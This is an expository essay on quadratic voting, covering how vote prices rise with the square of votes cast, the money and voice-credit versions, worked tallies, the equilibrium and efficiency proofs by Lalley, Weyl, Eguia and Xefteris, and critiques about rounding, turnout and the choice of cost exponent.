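# Quadratic voting and the question of which preferences and groups a voting rule should favour

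## Intense minorities, indifferent majorities and the rules of quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is a voting rule that lets people cast more than one vote on an issue, at a cost equal to the square of the number of votes they cast. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Voters pay either in money or in an artificial currency that everyone receives in equal amounts. The side with more votes wins, but a small group of people who care a great deal can outvote a larger group who hardly care. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the rule in 2012. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about it since, and a few bodies have tried it, including a legislative caucus in Colorado and a city council in Brazil.

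### What a majority vote leaves out

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, describe a community deciding whether to spend tax money on a park. Ten thousand residents, many of them elderly or raising young children, would each gain $100 in benefits. Another 11,000 would rather keep the money, but the park would leave each of them worse off by the equivalent of only $2. In a referendum, the park loses by a thousand votes. The community gives up a gain of $1,000,000 to avoid a loss of $22,000, leaving it $978,000 worse off than if it had built the park.

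If the 11,000 opponents each stood to lose $200 instead, the vote count would be the same, but rejecting the park would now be right by the same arithmetic, since losses of $2,200,000 would exceed gains of $1,000,000. A ballot paper records which outcome a person prefers but not the intensity of that preference, or how much the person cares, so these two very different communities produce identical results.

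Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Weyl measure intensity by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get their preferred outcome. They write as advocates, and had already founded a company to commercialise quadratic voting when the article appeared.

A defender of majority rule can reply that if all citizens are equal, the fairest rule is to let the larger number decide, and that the park's supporters may win next time. Critics of majority rule usually worry about persistent minorities, groups that lose on most issues year after year, and the park's supporters need not be one. Posner and Weyl answer that taking turns at losing does not repair the damage. Suppose every public project in a series gives 100 to each of two groups and takes 300 from a third. A majority approves every project. If three groups take turns at losing, then after three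 projects each has gained 200 and lost 300, so all are equally worse off.

### Dahl's problem of intensity

Political scientists usually trace the problem of intensity to Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Dahl's hard case was a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority that very strongly prefers another. Dahl wrote that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally "might find it intolerable" here, in a passage quoted in Kendall and Carey's *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968). Dahl added that probably nobody would defend the rule for every situation.

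In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) read Dahl as holding, on both ethical and practical grounds, that a minority should be able to prevail over a majority when, and only when, the minority feels strongly and the majority is indifferent. On this reading, if the 11,000 opponents of the park also care a great deal, the 10,000 supporters have no special claim.

According to Kendall and Carey, Dahl gave no ethical justification for departing from majority rule in such cases and appealed to stability instead. They illustrated the issue with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have mild preferences among bridge, a film, chamber music and conversation. The fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and "cares enormously" that they sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observed that some theorists find it obvious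 that he should have his way, because it is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel, but they rejected the idea that intense preferences should win simply because they are intense.

The two readings favour different minorities. Keeping the peace requires attention to a minority able to make trouble, while fairness requires attention to the one with most at stake, which may be too weak or too scattered to trouble anybody. Dahl had dangerous conflict in mind. Hill (2022) points out in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* that Dahl's *Preface* attributes the American Civil War to intense preferences about the western lands.

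Dahl saw no realistic way to give an intense minority whatever it deserved. Casella and Sanchez list three obstacles: intensity is hard to observe, it is hard to decide when the case applies, and the rules of the American constitution had other purposes. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of unsigned graduate-school reading notes, reports that he concluded no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, and that he thought judicial review and the equal representation of states in the Senate were inadequate. The Senate fails because it gives extra weight to the residents of small states whether or not they care about the matter. Posner and Weyl similarly complain that judges tend to protect the minorities that belonged to the political coalition that appointed those judges a generation earlier.

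Dahl did think that the American system offered minorities something. According to the account of the *Preface* in *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse 1982), elections and continuous political competition produce "minorities rule", in which leaders have to bargain with many organised groups, and an active and legitimate group can probably make itself heard at some stage. This helps groups that are already active, but it doesn't ensure that the result will match how much they care.

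A voting rule might remove one of these obstacles, the difficulty of observing intensity, but simply asking people how much they care does not. Suppose the community in the park example asked each resident to name a sum and built the park if the supporters' total was larger than the opponents'. A resident who valued the park at $10 would do better to say $100, and opponents would exaggerate too, because nobody has to pay the sum they name. People can make their claims more believable by giving up time or money, and Hill interprets rallies, donations and volunteering as ways for voters to show candidates how much they care. A much older method was used in Spartan assemblies, which voted by shouting while men shut in a nearby house judged which shout was louder. Quadratic voting instead has people buy votes at set prices.

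### The rules and a tally by hand

The price list is short.

| Votes on one issue | Cost of the last vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 |

In the version that Posner and Weyl defend, voters use money to buy as many votes as they like for or against a proposal. The side with more votes wins, and the government shares the proceeds among the voters. If a town of one thousand people spends $10,000 on votes, everyone gets $10 back, so a resident who bought three votes for $9 gains a net $1 and one who bought ten votes for $100 loses a net $90.

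A voter pays the square of the number of votes they buy, so the price of each additional vote rises in even steps. As a result, a person who cares twice as much buys about twice as many votes. This holds as long as voters believe they have the same marginal pivotality, the chance that one more vote changes the result.

Quadratic voting can choose a different option from majority rule, as an example with three voters shows. Ann and Bob prefer option A, and each would pay $1 to get it. Carol prefers option B and would pay $3. Suppose that buying n votes costs n² cents, and that all three believe each extra vote raises their chance of getting their way by two percentage points. An extra vote is then worth 2 cents each to Ann and Bob, and 6 cents to Carol. Ann and Bob each buy one vote for 1 cent and stop, because a second would cost 3 cents more. Carol buys three votes, because the third costs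 an extra 5 cents and a fourth would cost another 7. Option B therefore wins by three votes to two, although most of the voters prefer A.

| Voter | Prefers | Would pay | Votes bought | Cost | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | $1 | 1 | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Bob | A | $1 | 1 | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Carol | B | $3 | 3 | 9 cents | 1 cent |

A wins by two votes to one under majority rule, but B wins by three to two under quadratic voting. Each refund in this example is the average of what the other two voters paid. This variant on equal shares ensures that nobody can raise their own refund by spending more.

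Economists call B the efficient choice because the total willingness to pay for it is larger, $3 against $2, regardless of who gains or loses. The argument for choosing B is that Carol could offer Ann and Bob $1.33 each to switch from A, which would leave all three about 33 cents better off than under A. But quadratic voting doesn't make Carol pay that compensation. After the refund, Ann and Bob have each gained 4 cents and lost an outcome worth $1 to them.

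The example also simplifies by using only three voters. Posner and Weyl say that the rule works best with many. In a small group, someone with an extreme preference knows that the others have not allowed for it, and so judges the chance of a tie differently from everyone else. It is therefore safer to treat Ann, Bob and Carol as three large blocs of equal size.

In the park example, each supporter would buy fifty times as many votes as each opponent. If each opponent bought one vote, the park would win by 500,000 votes to 11,000. But if each opponent had stood to lose more than about $91, the opponents would have defeated the park under quadratic voting too, because there are slightly more of them.

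### Money or credits

The version described so far uses money. In the credit version, everyone gets the same budget of voice credits, an artificial currency that can be used only for votes, to spread over several issues. The number of credits needed on each issue is still the square of the number of votes cast. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single issue, five votes on each of four issues, or one vote on each of a hundred. Casella and Sanchez describe this as a penalty on concentration, because the effective votes on any referendum equal the square root of the credits a voter puts there. No refund is needed because leftover credits have no use outside the ballot.

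In the money version, Carol therefore gives up whatever else she could have bought with 9 cents, while in the credit version she gives up influence over the other items on the ballot. This difference can change the result. Suppose the three voters each have 100 credits to spend across two issues. Ann and Bob care only about the choice between A and B, so they each spend all their credits on it and cast ten votes. Carol cares equally about both issues, so she splits her credits and casts about seven votes on each. A now wins by twenty votes to about seven, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed and Carol would still pay $3 for B.

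The two versions therefore measure different things. When people buy votes with money, their votes reflect how much an outcome matters to them compared with everything else they could buy, which invites the objection that a dollar means less to the rich. Votes bought with credits reflect how much an outcome matters compared with the rest of the ballot, so a person who cares deeply about every item is treated exactly like a person who cares mildly about every item. Some arguments for and against quadratic voting apply to only one version. The finding that B is efficient in the tally above applies to the money version.

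### Where the idea came from

Quadratic voting grew out of the older economic problem of how to get people to reveal what a public good is worth to them. In 1954 Paul Samuelson concluded that no decentralised scheme could do this, because any one person could gain by misreporting. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the solution to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Tideman and Plassmann describe the general principle as requiring people to bear the costs that their choices impose on others.

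Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves applied the principle to public decisions in the 1970s. Everyone states a willingness to pay, the option with the larger total wins, and a person pays only if their statement changed the result. If everyone else favours a project by a net $500,000 and one opponent announces $600,000, the project fails and that opponent owes $500,000. The scheme rewards honesty in theory, but two people can manipulate it. If both announce a billion dollars for the same option, neither alone has changed the result, so they get what they want and pay nothing.

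Groves and John Ledyard introduced the squared payment in 1977. Participants in their scheme asked for more or less of a public good, such as more or fewer acres of park, and essentially paid the square of the change they requested. In 1980 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser suggested that people could make such requests for several public goods at once using an artificial currency, with a fixed total for the squares of each person's requests, which is close to the budget in the credit version. Both schemes suited quantities that can be adjusted in small steps, and in practice they needed repeated rounds to reach a result.

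In a 2012 paper, Weyl applied the squared price to a single yes-or-no decision made in one round. The economists Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang developed a closely related rule in which people bid directly instead of buying votes, but whoever runs it must already know a good deal about how preferences are distributed. Casella and Sanchez credit quadratic voting to Goeree and Zhang as well as to Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley. Most of the claims for the money version depend on Lalley and Weyl's proof that, under standard assumptions, the outcome approaches the efficient one as the number of voters grows.

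### Whom the rule favours

The proof concerns total willingness to pay, and nobody can tell from the votes why Carol would pay $3. She may need option B badly, she may simply have more money than Ann and Bob, or she may want B because it would stop them from living in a way she dislikes. Her three votes count the same in each case. Whether they should depends on what a collective decision should aim at, whose preferences should count, and which of those preferences should count. Any voting rule, including majority rule, presupposes some answer to these questions. The squared price moves power towards some voters and away from others, which raises the questions of which voters gain and whether they should.

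## Why votes cost their square

The claim that quadratic voting finds the efficient option depends on how a voter decides whether to buy one more vote. Let u be the most, in dollars, that the voter would pay to get option A instead of option B, with u negative for a voter who prefers B. Let p be the voter's marginal pivotality. One more vote is worth p times u to the voter. Ann, in the tally of three voters, would pay at most $1 to get A instead of B and estimated p at 2 percent, so one more vote was worth 2 cents to her.

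### From one purchase to the result

Ann stopped at one vote because a second would have cost more than it was worth to her. If people can buy fractions of a vote, a voter who already holds v votes pays for a little more at a rate of 2v per vote, because that is how fast v² rises. The voter keeps buying while pu is larger than 2v and stops when they are equal:

v = pu / 2

Now add up the purchases of N voters who all have the same p. Votes for B count as negative, so the total V is the margin by which A wins or loses:

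V = (p / 2) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)

Since p is positive, V has the same sign as the sum in brackets. So A wins exactly when its supporters are together willing to pay more for it than its opponents are willing to pay to stop it.

The same side wins whether every voter puts p, their chance of changing the result, at one in ten or one in a million. Their estimates can be badly wrong, provided they are all wrong by the same factor. The scale of prices doesn't matter either. If votes cost ten times their square, everyone buys a tenth as many, so the result is the same.

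Economists call a voter who treats p as fixed a price-taker, by analogy with a shopper who ignores the effect of buying one loaf on the price of bread. Lalley and Weyl's early draft *Quadratic Voting* (2015) gives a reason to expect this behaviour. Total influence is limited, so in a large electorate almost everyone has very little of it, and a voter with little influence can hardly change the chance of a tie.

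### Why no other price list works

A flat price per vote fails this test. The economist Steve Landsburg points out in *Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog The Big Questions, that if votes cost $3 each, a voter who values a vote at $2 buys none, while one who values a vote at $4 may buy quite a few, although the second cares only twice as much.

More generally, let v votes cost c(v). The voter buys votes until the marginal cost, c′(v), equals pu. For votes to be proportional to u, c′(v) must be proportional to v, which happens only when c(v) is a fixed multiple of v².

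Lalley and Weyl (2017) prove this in *An Online Appendix to "Quadratic Voting"* by constructing, for any price list that isn't quadratic, an electorate in which the side willing to pay less in total wins. Suppose votes cost their cube, so that someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes. If 30 people would pay $40 each for A and 100 people would pay $10 each for B, the total is $1,200 for A and $1,000 for B. But if each of B's supporters buys one vote, each of A's buys two, and B wins by 100 votes to 60. The opposite error occurs if people who care four times as much buy six times as many votes. Twenty people who would pay $40 each, or $800 in total, then cast 120 votes and defeat 100 people who would pay $10 each, or $1,000 in total.

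The theorem requires a rule to choose correctly for every number of voters, every p and every possible set of values. Other rules often choose correctly without meeting that standard. Majority rule, for example, does so whenever everyone cares equally. The theorem also compares only rules that charge everyone from the same smooth price list, with each further vote costing more than the last. The scheme of Clarke and Groves is outside that class and is also efficient if voters don't collude. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge in their draft that many pricing schemes reach the efficient result when voters know each other's values. The square is therefore unique only among price lists of this kind, and only when all voters act on the same p.

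Lalley and Weyl's *Quadratic Voting* (2018) later restated the theorem for voice credits. The restated theorem holds only if there are so many issues, each so minor, that every voter puts a steady value on credits saved for later votes. It also requires defining the best outcome as the one with the largest total value in credits, after credits have been distributed in shares that the society considers fair. A ballot with two issues and no saving, like the one on which Carol had to split her credits, doesn't meet the first condition.

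### What happens when voters calculate exactly

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, dropped the assumption of a shared p and worked out how perfectly rational voters would behave in equilibrium. In equilibrium, no voter could do better by buying a different number of votes, given what everyone else buys. They found that voters in such an equilibrium do not all have the same p.

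Lalley and Weyl's model assumes that each voter's value is drawn at random from the same distribution, independently of everyone else's, and lies between fixed limits. Values are private, so they depend only on the voter's own tastes and would not change if the voter learned another person's opinion. Everyone knows the distribution, but nobody knows anyone else's value. Everyone votes, and cares only about the expected gain minus the cost. Lalley and Weyl also smoothed the payoff, so the outcome shifts gradually from B to A as the vote total crosses a band around zero. They compare this with a close election that leads to a recount, although they adopted it mainly for mathematical convenience, and they note that their theorems have no direct implications for a vote that flips at exactly zero.

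A voter still buys votes until pu equals 2v, but p now depends on v, because buying enough votes changes the chance that the total is near zero. The results depend on whether the average value, μ, is zero.

When the average value is zero, the two sides are evenly matched in advance. Lalley and Weyl call this case exceptional, but suggest that something like it may arise when two candidates tailor their platforms to divide the electorate. In this case, votes are very nearly proportional to values, with v ≈ βu, where β shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4) as the electorate grows. If everyone buys β votes per dollar of value, the vote total varies around zero by an amount proportional to β√N, so the chance that it lands close enough to zero for one voter to matter is proportional to 1/(β√N). Since β is proportional to that chance, by the formula for v above, β² is proportional to 1/√N, and β to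 N^(−1/4). In an electorate 10,000 times larger, each person buys about a tenth as many votes.

Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, if the vote always picks the option with the larger total willingness to pay, to 1, if it never does. In the balanced case, they prove that inefficiency tends to zero as the number of voters, N, grows, and they conjecture that the rate is 1/N. Goeree and Zhang (2017), in *One man, one bid*, reach a similar conclusion for their own rule. When neither option is the favourite in advance, bidding at a quadratic cost becomes fully efficient in the limit, while simple majority voting cannot become so.

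Now suppose that μ isn't zero. The average voter would pay $10 for A, and the strongest possible opponent would pay $10,000 for B. If the band around zero is narrow, the vote total settles at about 100 in favour of A, whether there are a hundred thousand voters or a hundred million, because 100 votes cost $10,000, which is just enough to deter nearly every opponent from overturning the result. Since the total stays the same as the electorate grows, most voters' purchases shrink in proportion to 1/N. Each buys v ≈ (T/μ) × (u/N) votes, where T is the total, here 100. With a million voters, a person of average opinion buys a ten-thousandth of a vote and spends a millionth of a cent.

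An opponent who would pay $9,000 buys about 0.09 of a vote by the same formula. But an opponent who would pay almost exactly $10,000, the top of the range, finds it worthwhile to buy about a hundred votes and overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. Extremists occupy a part of the range with width of order 1/N², and each of the N voters has about that chance of being in it, so the chance that the electorate contains an extremist is of order 1/N.

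The pattern has to look like this because a much lower or higher total would be inconsistent with voters' incentives. If the total were much lower, many moderate opponents would find it profitable to overturn the result, and B would usually win, which contradicts the assumption that A was ahead. If the total were much higher, nobody could profitably overturn the result, ties would almost never happen, and A's supporters would have no reason to buy the votes that made up the total. The small risk that an extremist will overturn the result gives everyone else a reason to buy votes.

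An extremist gets far more than proportional weight and defeats the side with the larger total willingness to pay. This happens with probability of order 1/N, so inefficiency still tends to zero as N grows. If the band around zero is wide, no extremists appear, and inefficiency also tends to zero.

How quickly inefficiency shrinks as the electorate grows depends on the assumption that values have limits. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, considers heavy-tailed distributions, in which values have no maximum and a few people care enormously. In the example he uses most often, inefficiency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so an electorate a hundred times larger has a tenth of the inefficiency, compared with a hundredth in the basic model.

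The assumption of private values also matters. People sometimes vote on which of two proposals will work better for all of them, and some know more than others. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas studied quadratic voting in this setting in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), they found that the rising price can push better-informed voters towards abstaining, so that quadratic voting does worse than a rule with a constant price per vote. Weyl expected quadratic voting to do better than majority rule, since people can buy more or fewer votes depending on the strength of their evidence, and he constructed an example in which it pools information and majority rule does not. The two findings are compatible because Weyl compared quadratic voting with one vote per person, while Benhaim and colleagues compared it with votes at a constant price.

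### Whether people would buy votes this way

Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, base an argument on how hard it is to imagine anyone going to a polling station to spend a fraction of a cent. In their example, a voter would gain $10,000 from the preferred result and has one chance in a million of changing it with one vote. Under the formula above, this person should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025. Someone with $100,000 at stake should spend a quarter of a cent.

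People who considered only their own expected gain would not vote, because getting to the polls takes time and trouble worth several dollars, far more than that gain. Kaplow and Kominers cite an estimate that one vote had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the American presidential election of 2008, and another that puts the figure for elections to the House of Representatives at about one in 89,000. Millions vote anyway, which suggests that they do it out of duty, habit or concern for what others think. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that a person who has just queued out of civic duty would then calculate how many votes to buy for the greatest selfish gain. That calculation would also require at least a rough estimate of the chance that a vote changes the result, and the correct estimate depends on an equilibrium that trained researchers find hard to follow.

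Critics expect people to buy round numbers of votes rather than the tiny fractions assumed in the theory. If everyone spends $1 on one vote, a person with $100,000 at stake has no more influence than a person with $10,000 at stake, and the result is the same as under majority rule. Random rounding errors don't solve the problem. If a million voters should each buy 0.005 votes, the right total is 5,000 votes, which rounding preserves only if 5,000 people round up to one vote and the other 995,000 round down to none. If one in ten rounds up, the total is twenty times too large.

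A minority of voters who don't calculate how many votes are worth buying can change the result. Suppose that a million people vote and that a quarter of them, chosen at random, spend $1 each. The other 750,000 calculate. The first group's 250,000 votes make any one vote less likely to matter, so a calculating voter with $10,000 at stake buys about 0.04 votes and one with $100,000 at stake buys about 0.4. Even if a tenth of the calculating voters have $100,000 at stake and the rest have $10,000, all 750,000 together cast fewer than 60,000 votes. Kaplow and Kominers describe this as a conjecture, because they did not solve for the full equilibrium.

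People who round their votes might still show some intensity by choosing a higher round number when they care more. But they might think in dollars, so that someone who cares ten times as much spends $100 while another spends $10. Votes would then rise only with the square root of intensity.

Social pressure could matter more than any of this. A religious leader might tell a congregation to spend at least as much on votes as they give to the collection, perhaps $10. Each member would cast about 3.2 votes, while a neighbour who spends $1 would cast one. In an ordinary election, leaders can influence whether their followers vote and whom they support, but under quadratic voting they can also increase the number of votes each follower casts. Groups with strong norms of giving would gain, whether or not their members care more about the issue.

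Long ballots create another problem, because people may set a budget of $10 or $50 for the whole ballot and spend nothing on proposals that seem to have no chance of passing. A small group might then pass a proposal that nearly everyone opposes. Under the exact theory, the many opponents would each buy a small fraction of a vote and almost always stop it.

The theory does no better if people turn out only when they expect to gain by it. If the cost of going to vote varies from person to person, regardless of preferences, the expected gain under one person, one vote is pu, so turnout rises in proportion to intensity. Majority rule then gives the efficient result, because people who care more are more likely to vote. Under quadratic voting, the net gain after paying for votes is p²u²/4, so turnout rises with the square of intensity. Voters also buy votes in proportion to intensity, so a group's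 total rises with the cube. Someone who cares twice as much counts, on average, eight times as much. Kaplow and Kominers think this result has little practical importance, because the model implies that hardly anyone votes in a large election.

They acknowledge that most of their case is reasoning about how people would probably behave. The laboratory evidence available at the time pointed the other way. Lalley and Weyl report that participants bought votes roughly in proportion to their values, with some noise, though not exactly as the equilibrium predicts. But the experiments used small groups, in which one vote has a real chance of changing the result and nobody has to consider spending a fraction of a cent.

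### Voters who overrate their influence or enjoy voting

Weyl had taken up part of the problem in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, before Kaplow and Kominers wrote. He asked what would happen if voters behaved in either of two ways that could explain high turnout. They might overestimate their chance of changing the result, or they might get satisfaction from each vote they cast, regardless of its effect.

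In both models Weyl multiplies each voter's motive for buying votes by a random factor that averages 1 and has no connection with the voter's value. Where the two sides are evenly matched, this adds noise that doesn't disappear as the electorate grows. If s² is the variance of the random factor, inefficiency tends to

1/2 − 1 / (2√(1 + s²))

With a noise variance of 1, quadratic voting's inefficiency is about 15 percent. Majority rule ignores intensity, and its inefficiency in the evenly matched case is about 10 percent if values follow a normal distribution. Quadratic voting therefore does worse than majority rule once the variance passes 0.57. Weyl argues that the noise would have to be extremely large for majority rule to do better in realistic cases. That is right where people differ widely in how much they care, and in a heavy-tailed example the variance would have to reach about 50.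 But he calls only a standard deviation much above 1 implausible, and a variance of 0.57 is a standard deviation of about 0.75. If most people care roughly equally, ordinary errors could be enough to make majority rule the better method.

The noise may not persist if some people vote to affect the published share of the vote, because their satisfaction from each vote falls as the total number of votes rises. In that case inefficiency still tends to zero, and with a variance of 1 it is about a quarter of a percent in a town of 10,000.

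Voters who enjoy voting and voters who overrate their influence can both make quadratic voting work better when one side is ahead in total willingness to pay. They buy far more votes than rational voters would, so an extremist has to buy far more to overturn the result. In the heavy-tailed example, as the number of voters N grows, inefficiency falls in proportion to 1/√N if voters are rational, 1/N² if they enjoy voting, and N^(−7/5) if they overrate their influence enough to spend $10 on voting in a presidential election worth $5,000 to them.

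These results do not answer the objection about round numbers. Weyl assumes that expressive voters enjoy each vote in proportion to how much they care about the result, so their votes reflect how strongly they feel. A person who spends $1 out of civic duty, whatever the stakes, does not fit the model. If most voters are like that, extremists still have trouble swaying the result, but so does everyone else who cares strongly.

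Weyl did not prove these results rigorously, but put his confidence in the ones about mistaken and expressive voters at 90 percent or more. The abstract of the published version of *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* adds the condition that voters' mistakes and other motives are uncorrelated with their values. Weyl concedes in the draft that a correlation would probably leave some inefficiency no matter how large the electorate, but he does not consider such a correlation realistic.

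### Who gains when people judge their influence differently

If each voter has a different p, the vote total becomes half the sum of each person's p times that person's u. A preference then counts in proportion both to how much its holder would pay and to how much influence the holder believes one vote has. In the earlier example, Ann, Bob and Carol would pay $1, $1 and $3, and all believed that an extra vote raised their chances by two percentage points. If Ann and Bob instead believe that it raises their chances by four points, a vote is worth 4 cents to each of them, and each buys two. Carol still buys three, so A now wins by four votes to three, although nobody's willingness to pay has changed.

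Voters can differ in how close they expect a race to be without anyone making a mistake. Weyl considers voters who don't know the distribution of values and treat their own opinion as a poll of one person. Supporters of the expected loser then have some evidence that their side is stronger than people think, so they expect a closer race than supporters of the expected winner do. Weyl gives the example of the 2012 American election, which Republicans thought more likely to be close than Democrats did. The underdog's supporters therefore buy more votes per dollar of value, and their side wins some contests that it should lose by the standard of efficiency.

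In Weyl's examples, the bias towards the underdog never causes more than 5 percent inefficiency. In the one modelled on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, quadratic voting has an inefficiency of 4 percent and majority rule 47 percent. The bias is self-limiting, because if it grew large enough to make the underdog the favourite, it would begin to help the other side. Majority rule does better only in special cases, such as when values are spread symmetrically around their average. Majority rule is then fully efficient, while quadratic voting has an inefficiency of up to 2.2 percent if the distributions are normal.

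Mistaken beliefs have no such limit, because the results don't force people to correct them. People who trust the slogan that every vote counts would gain influence, as would supporters of any campaign that persuades them the race is close, while people who think voting never changes anything would lose it. A voter certain of the result buys no votes, however much is at stake. Members of a persistent minority might reasonably become certain after enough defeats, and would then give up the extra influence that the squared price offers to people who care a great deal.

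## How the cost curve weighs numbers against intensity

The exponent in the price determines how much extra influence goes to people who care a great deal. A town could charge v^1.5 or v³ for v votes instead of v², and each choice would give a different weight to how strongly people on a side feel relative to how many of them there are.

Let v votes cost v to the power k, where k is the cost exponent. A little more then costs kv^(k−1) per vote. Setting this equal to pu, as for the square, gives

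v = (pu / k)^(1/(k−1))

If everyone has the same p, votes are proportional to u^(1/(k−1)). The exponent is 1 for the square (k = 2) and 1/2 for the cube (k = 3). At k = 1.5 it is 2, so someone who cares four times as much buys sixteen times as many votes.

### Sixty voters against forty

Suppose that 60 voters prefer A and would each pay $1 to get it, while 40 prefer B and would each pay $2. In the table, votes are scaled so that each supporter of A buys one, which does not affect who wins. The last column shows how many times more strongly a 40 percent minority must feel than the majority to win.

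| Cost exponent k | Votes per supporter of B | Total for B | Total for A | Intensity ratio a 40% minority needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 160 | 60 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 56.6 | 60 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 50.4 | 60 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 43.2 | 60 | 38.4 |

With the same preferences, the minority wins at k = 2 and loses at k = 3. The result changes at a k of about 2.71.

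The exponent matters even more for smaller groups. A lone dissenter among 100 voters can offset the other 99 only by caring about 10 times as much as each of them at k = 1.5, 99 times as much at k = 2, and 9,801 times as much at k = 3.

When the exponent k is very high, the rule becomes majority rule. If k is 100 and prices are in dollars, nine-tenths of a vote costs less than a hundredth of a cent, while 1.1 votes cost about $13,800, so nearly everyone buys about one vote, however strongly they feel. As k falls towards 1, the price per vote becomes nearly flat, and small differences in intensity produce enormous differences in votes. At k = 1.01, someone who cares 10 percent more than a neighbour buys about 13,800 times as many votes, so the voter who cares most decides the outcome.

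Lalley and Weyl call this second extreme dictatorship and link it to the common fear that vote trading would hand power to special interests. In *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) analysed markets in which voters buy and sell votes among themselves at a going price, and tested the theory in the laboratory. They reached a related result, that in equilibrium the person who cares most gets their way.

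### What else passes through the curve

At k = 2 only the total willingness to pay on each side matters, but at any other exponent its distribution matters too. Suppose that B's 40 supporters would still pay $80 between them, but 39 would pay $1 each and the last would pay $41. At k = 2 they still cast 80 votes. At k = 3 they cast about 45, fewer than the 56.6 they cast when each would pay $2. At k = 1.5 they cast 1,720, of which one person casts 1,681. Exponents below 2 therefore favour a side with a few fanatics, while exponents above 2 favour a side whose members care to a similar degree.

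The curve also treats willingness to pay the same whether it comes from wealth or from intensity. A rich person may be willing to pay five times as much as a poor person who cares equally, but at k = 4 the rich person buys only 1.7 times as many votes. The gap in votes is the same between two people of equal means when one cares five times as much as the other. A voter who believes a vote is twice as likely to matter as it really is buys four times as many votes as they should at k = 1.5, twice as many at k = 2 and 1.41 times as many at k = 3. Raising the exponent therefore makes the result less sensitive to wealth and to mistakes about influence, but also less sensitive to intensity.

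### The rules that vote buying can produce

So far, every voter has had the same p and prices have followed an exact power. Jon Eguia of Michigan State University and Dimitrios Xefteris of the University of Cyprus dropped both simplifications in *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms* (2021). They asked which collective decisions a large electorate can reach when people pay a rising price for votes.

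In the model, each voter has a level of wealth and a strength of preference for A or B, and knows only their own. An extra dollar may be worth less to the rich than to the poor. Everyone buys votes from the same price list, whichever option they support, and each person's payment is split equally among the other voters. Additional votes for A make it more likely to win, but no lead guarantees victory.

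Their theorem uses the elasticity of the price list, which is the percentage by which the total cost rises when a voter buys 1 percent more votes. For a price of v^k the elasticity is k at every point. For other price lists it changes as v grows, and Eguia and Xefteris take its limit as v approaches zero, which they call κ (kappa). They prove that if κ is greater than 1, then as the electorate grows, the probability approaches 1 that the winner is the option chosen by the following rule: raise each person's willingness to pay to the power

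ρ = 1 / (κ − 1)

then add up the results on each side and pick the larger total. The number ρ (rho) measures how much intensity counts relative to the number of supporters. The whole family of rules is named after the economist Abram Bergson, who studied such sums in the 1930s.

| Weight on intensity, ρ | Cost exponent | What the rule adds up on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches 0 | Approaches infinity | Number of supporters (majority rule) |
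| 1/2 | 3 | Square roots of willingness to pay |
| 1 | 2 | Willingness to pay |
| 2 | 1.5 | Squares of willingness to pay |
| Approaches infinity | Approaches 1 | Nothing: the person willing to pay most decides |

The row for ρ = 1 gives the efficient choice. This is also the utilitarian choice if an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, the usual assumption in work on quadratic voting. Majority rule and rule by the most intense voter are limits that a price list can approach but not reach.

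The proof follows the reasoning behind the formula for v. As the electorate grows, the chance that one more vote changes the outcome shrinks towards zero, so everyone buys a tiny quantity of votes. Eguia and Xefteris show that the ratio between any two voters' chances approaches one. The ratio between their purchases then depends only on their willingness to pay and on the shape of the price list near zero, which is why the theorem needs only κ.

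A price of v² + v³ therefore gives the same results as v² in a large electorate, because each voter buys so few votes that the cubed term is negligible. A price of v² + v^1.5 gives the same results as v^1.5, although the squared term is ten times larger at a hundred votes. Eguia and Xefteris also give a more unusual example, a price function with κ = 2 built from a cosine and a logarithm. They suppose that about a quarter of the voters would pay around $10 for one option and the rest around $1 for the other. With 10,000 voters or more, the efficient option wins more than 99.9 percent of the time under the squared price, more than 99.5 percent under the unusual price, and less than 0.01 percent under majority rule.

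This doesn't contradict Lalley and Weyl's proof that only a quadratic cost works, because that proof covers electorates of every size. Eguia and Xefteris require only that a pricing rule almost always lead to the correct choice once the electorate is large enough.

The theorem covers almost every distribution of wealth and opinion. Eguia and Xefteris exclude from their proof populations that are exactly balanced in advance by the rule's own measure, but they think the theorem probably holds there too. A more serious restriction is that people must be able to buy tiny fractions of a vote. If they can buy only whole votes, the shape of the cost curve near zero has no effect, and the outcome depends on the prices of the first few votes.

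Taking part must also cost nothing in itself. If voting carries even a small fixed cost, then in a large electorate only the people willing to pay the most will vote, so only their preferences count. Eguia and Xefteris say the organisers could cover this cost or require a small random sample to vote, such as 1,000 people out of a million. They concede that either remedy may be impractical.

### How large the electorate has to be

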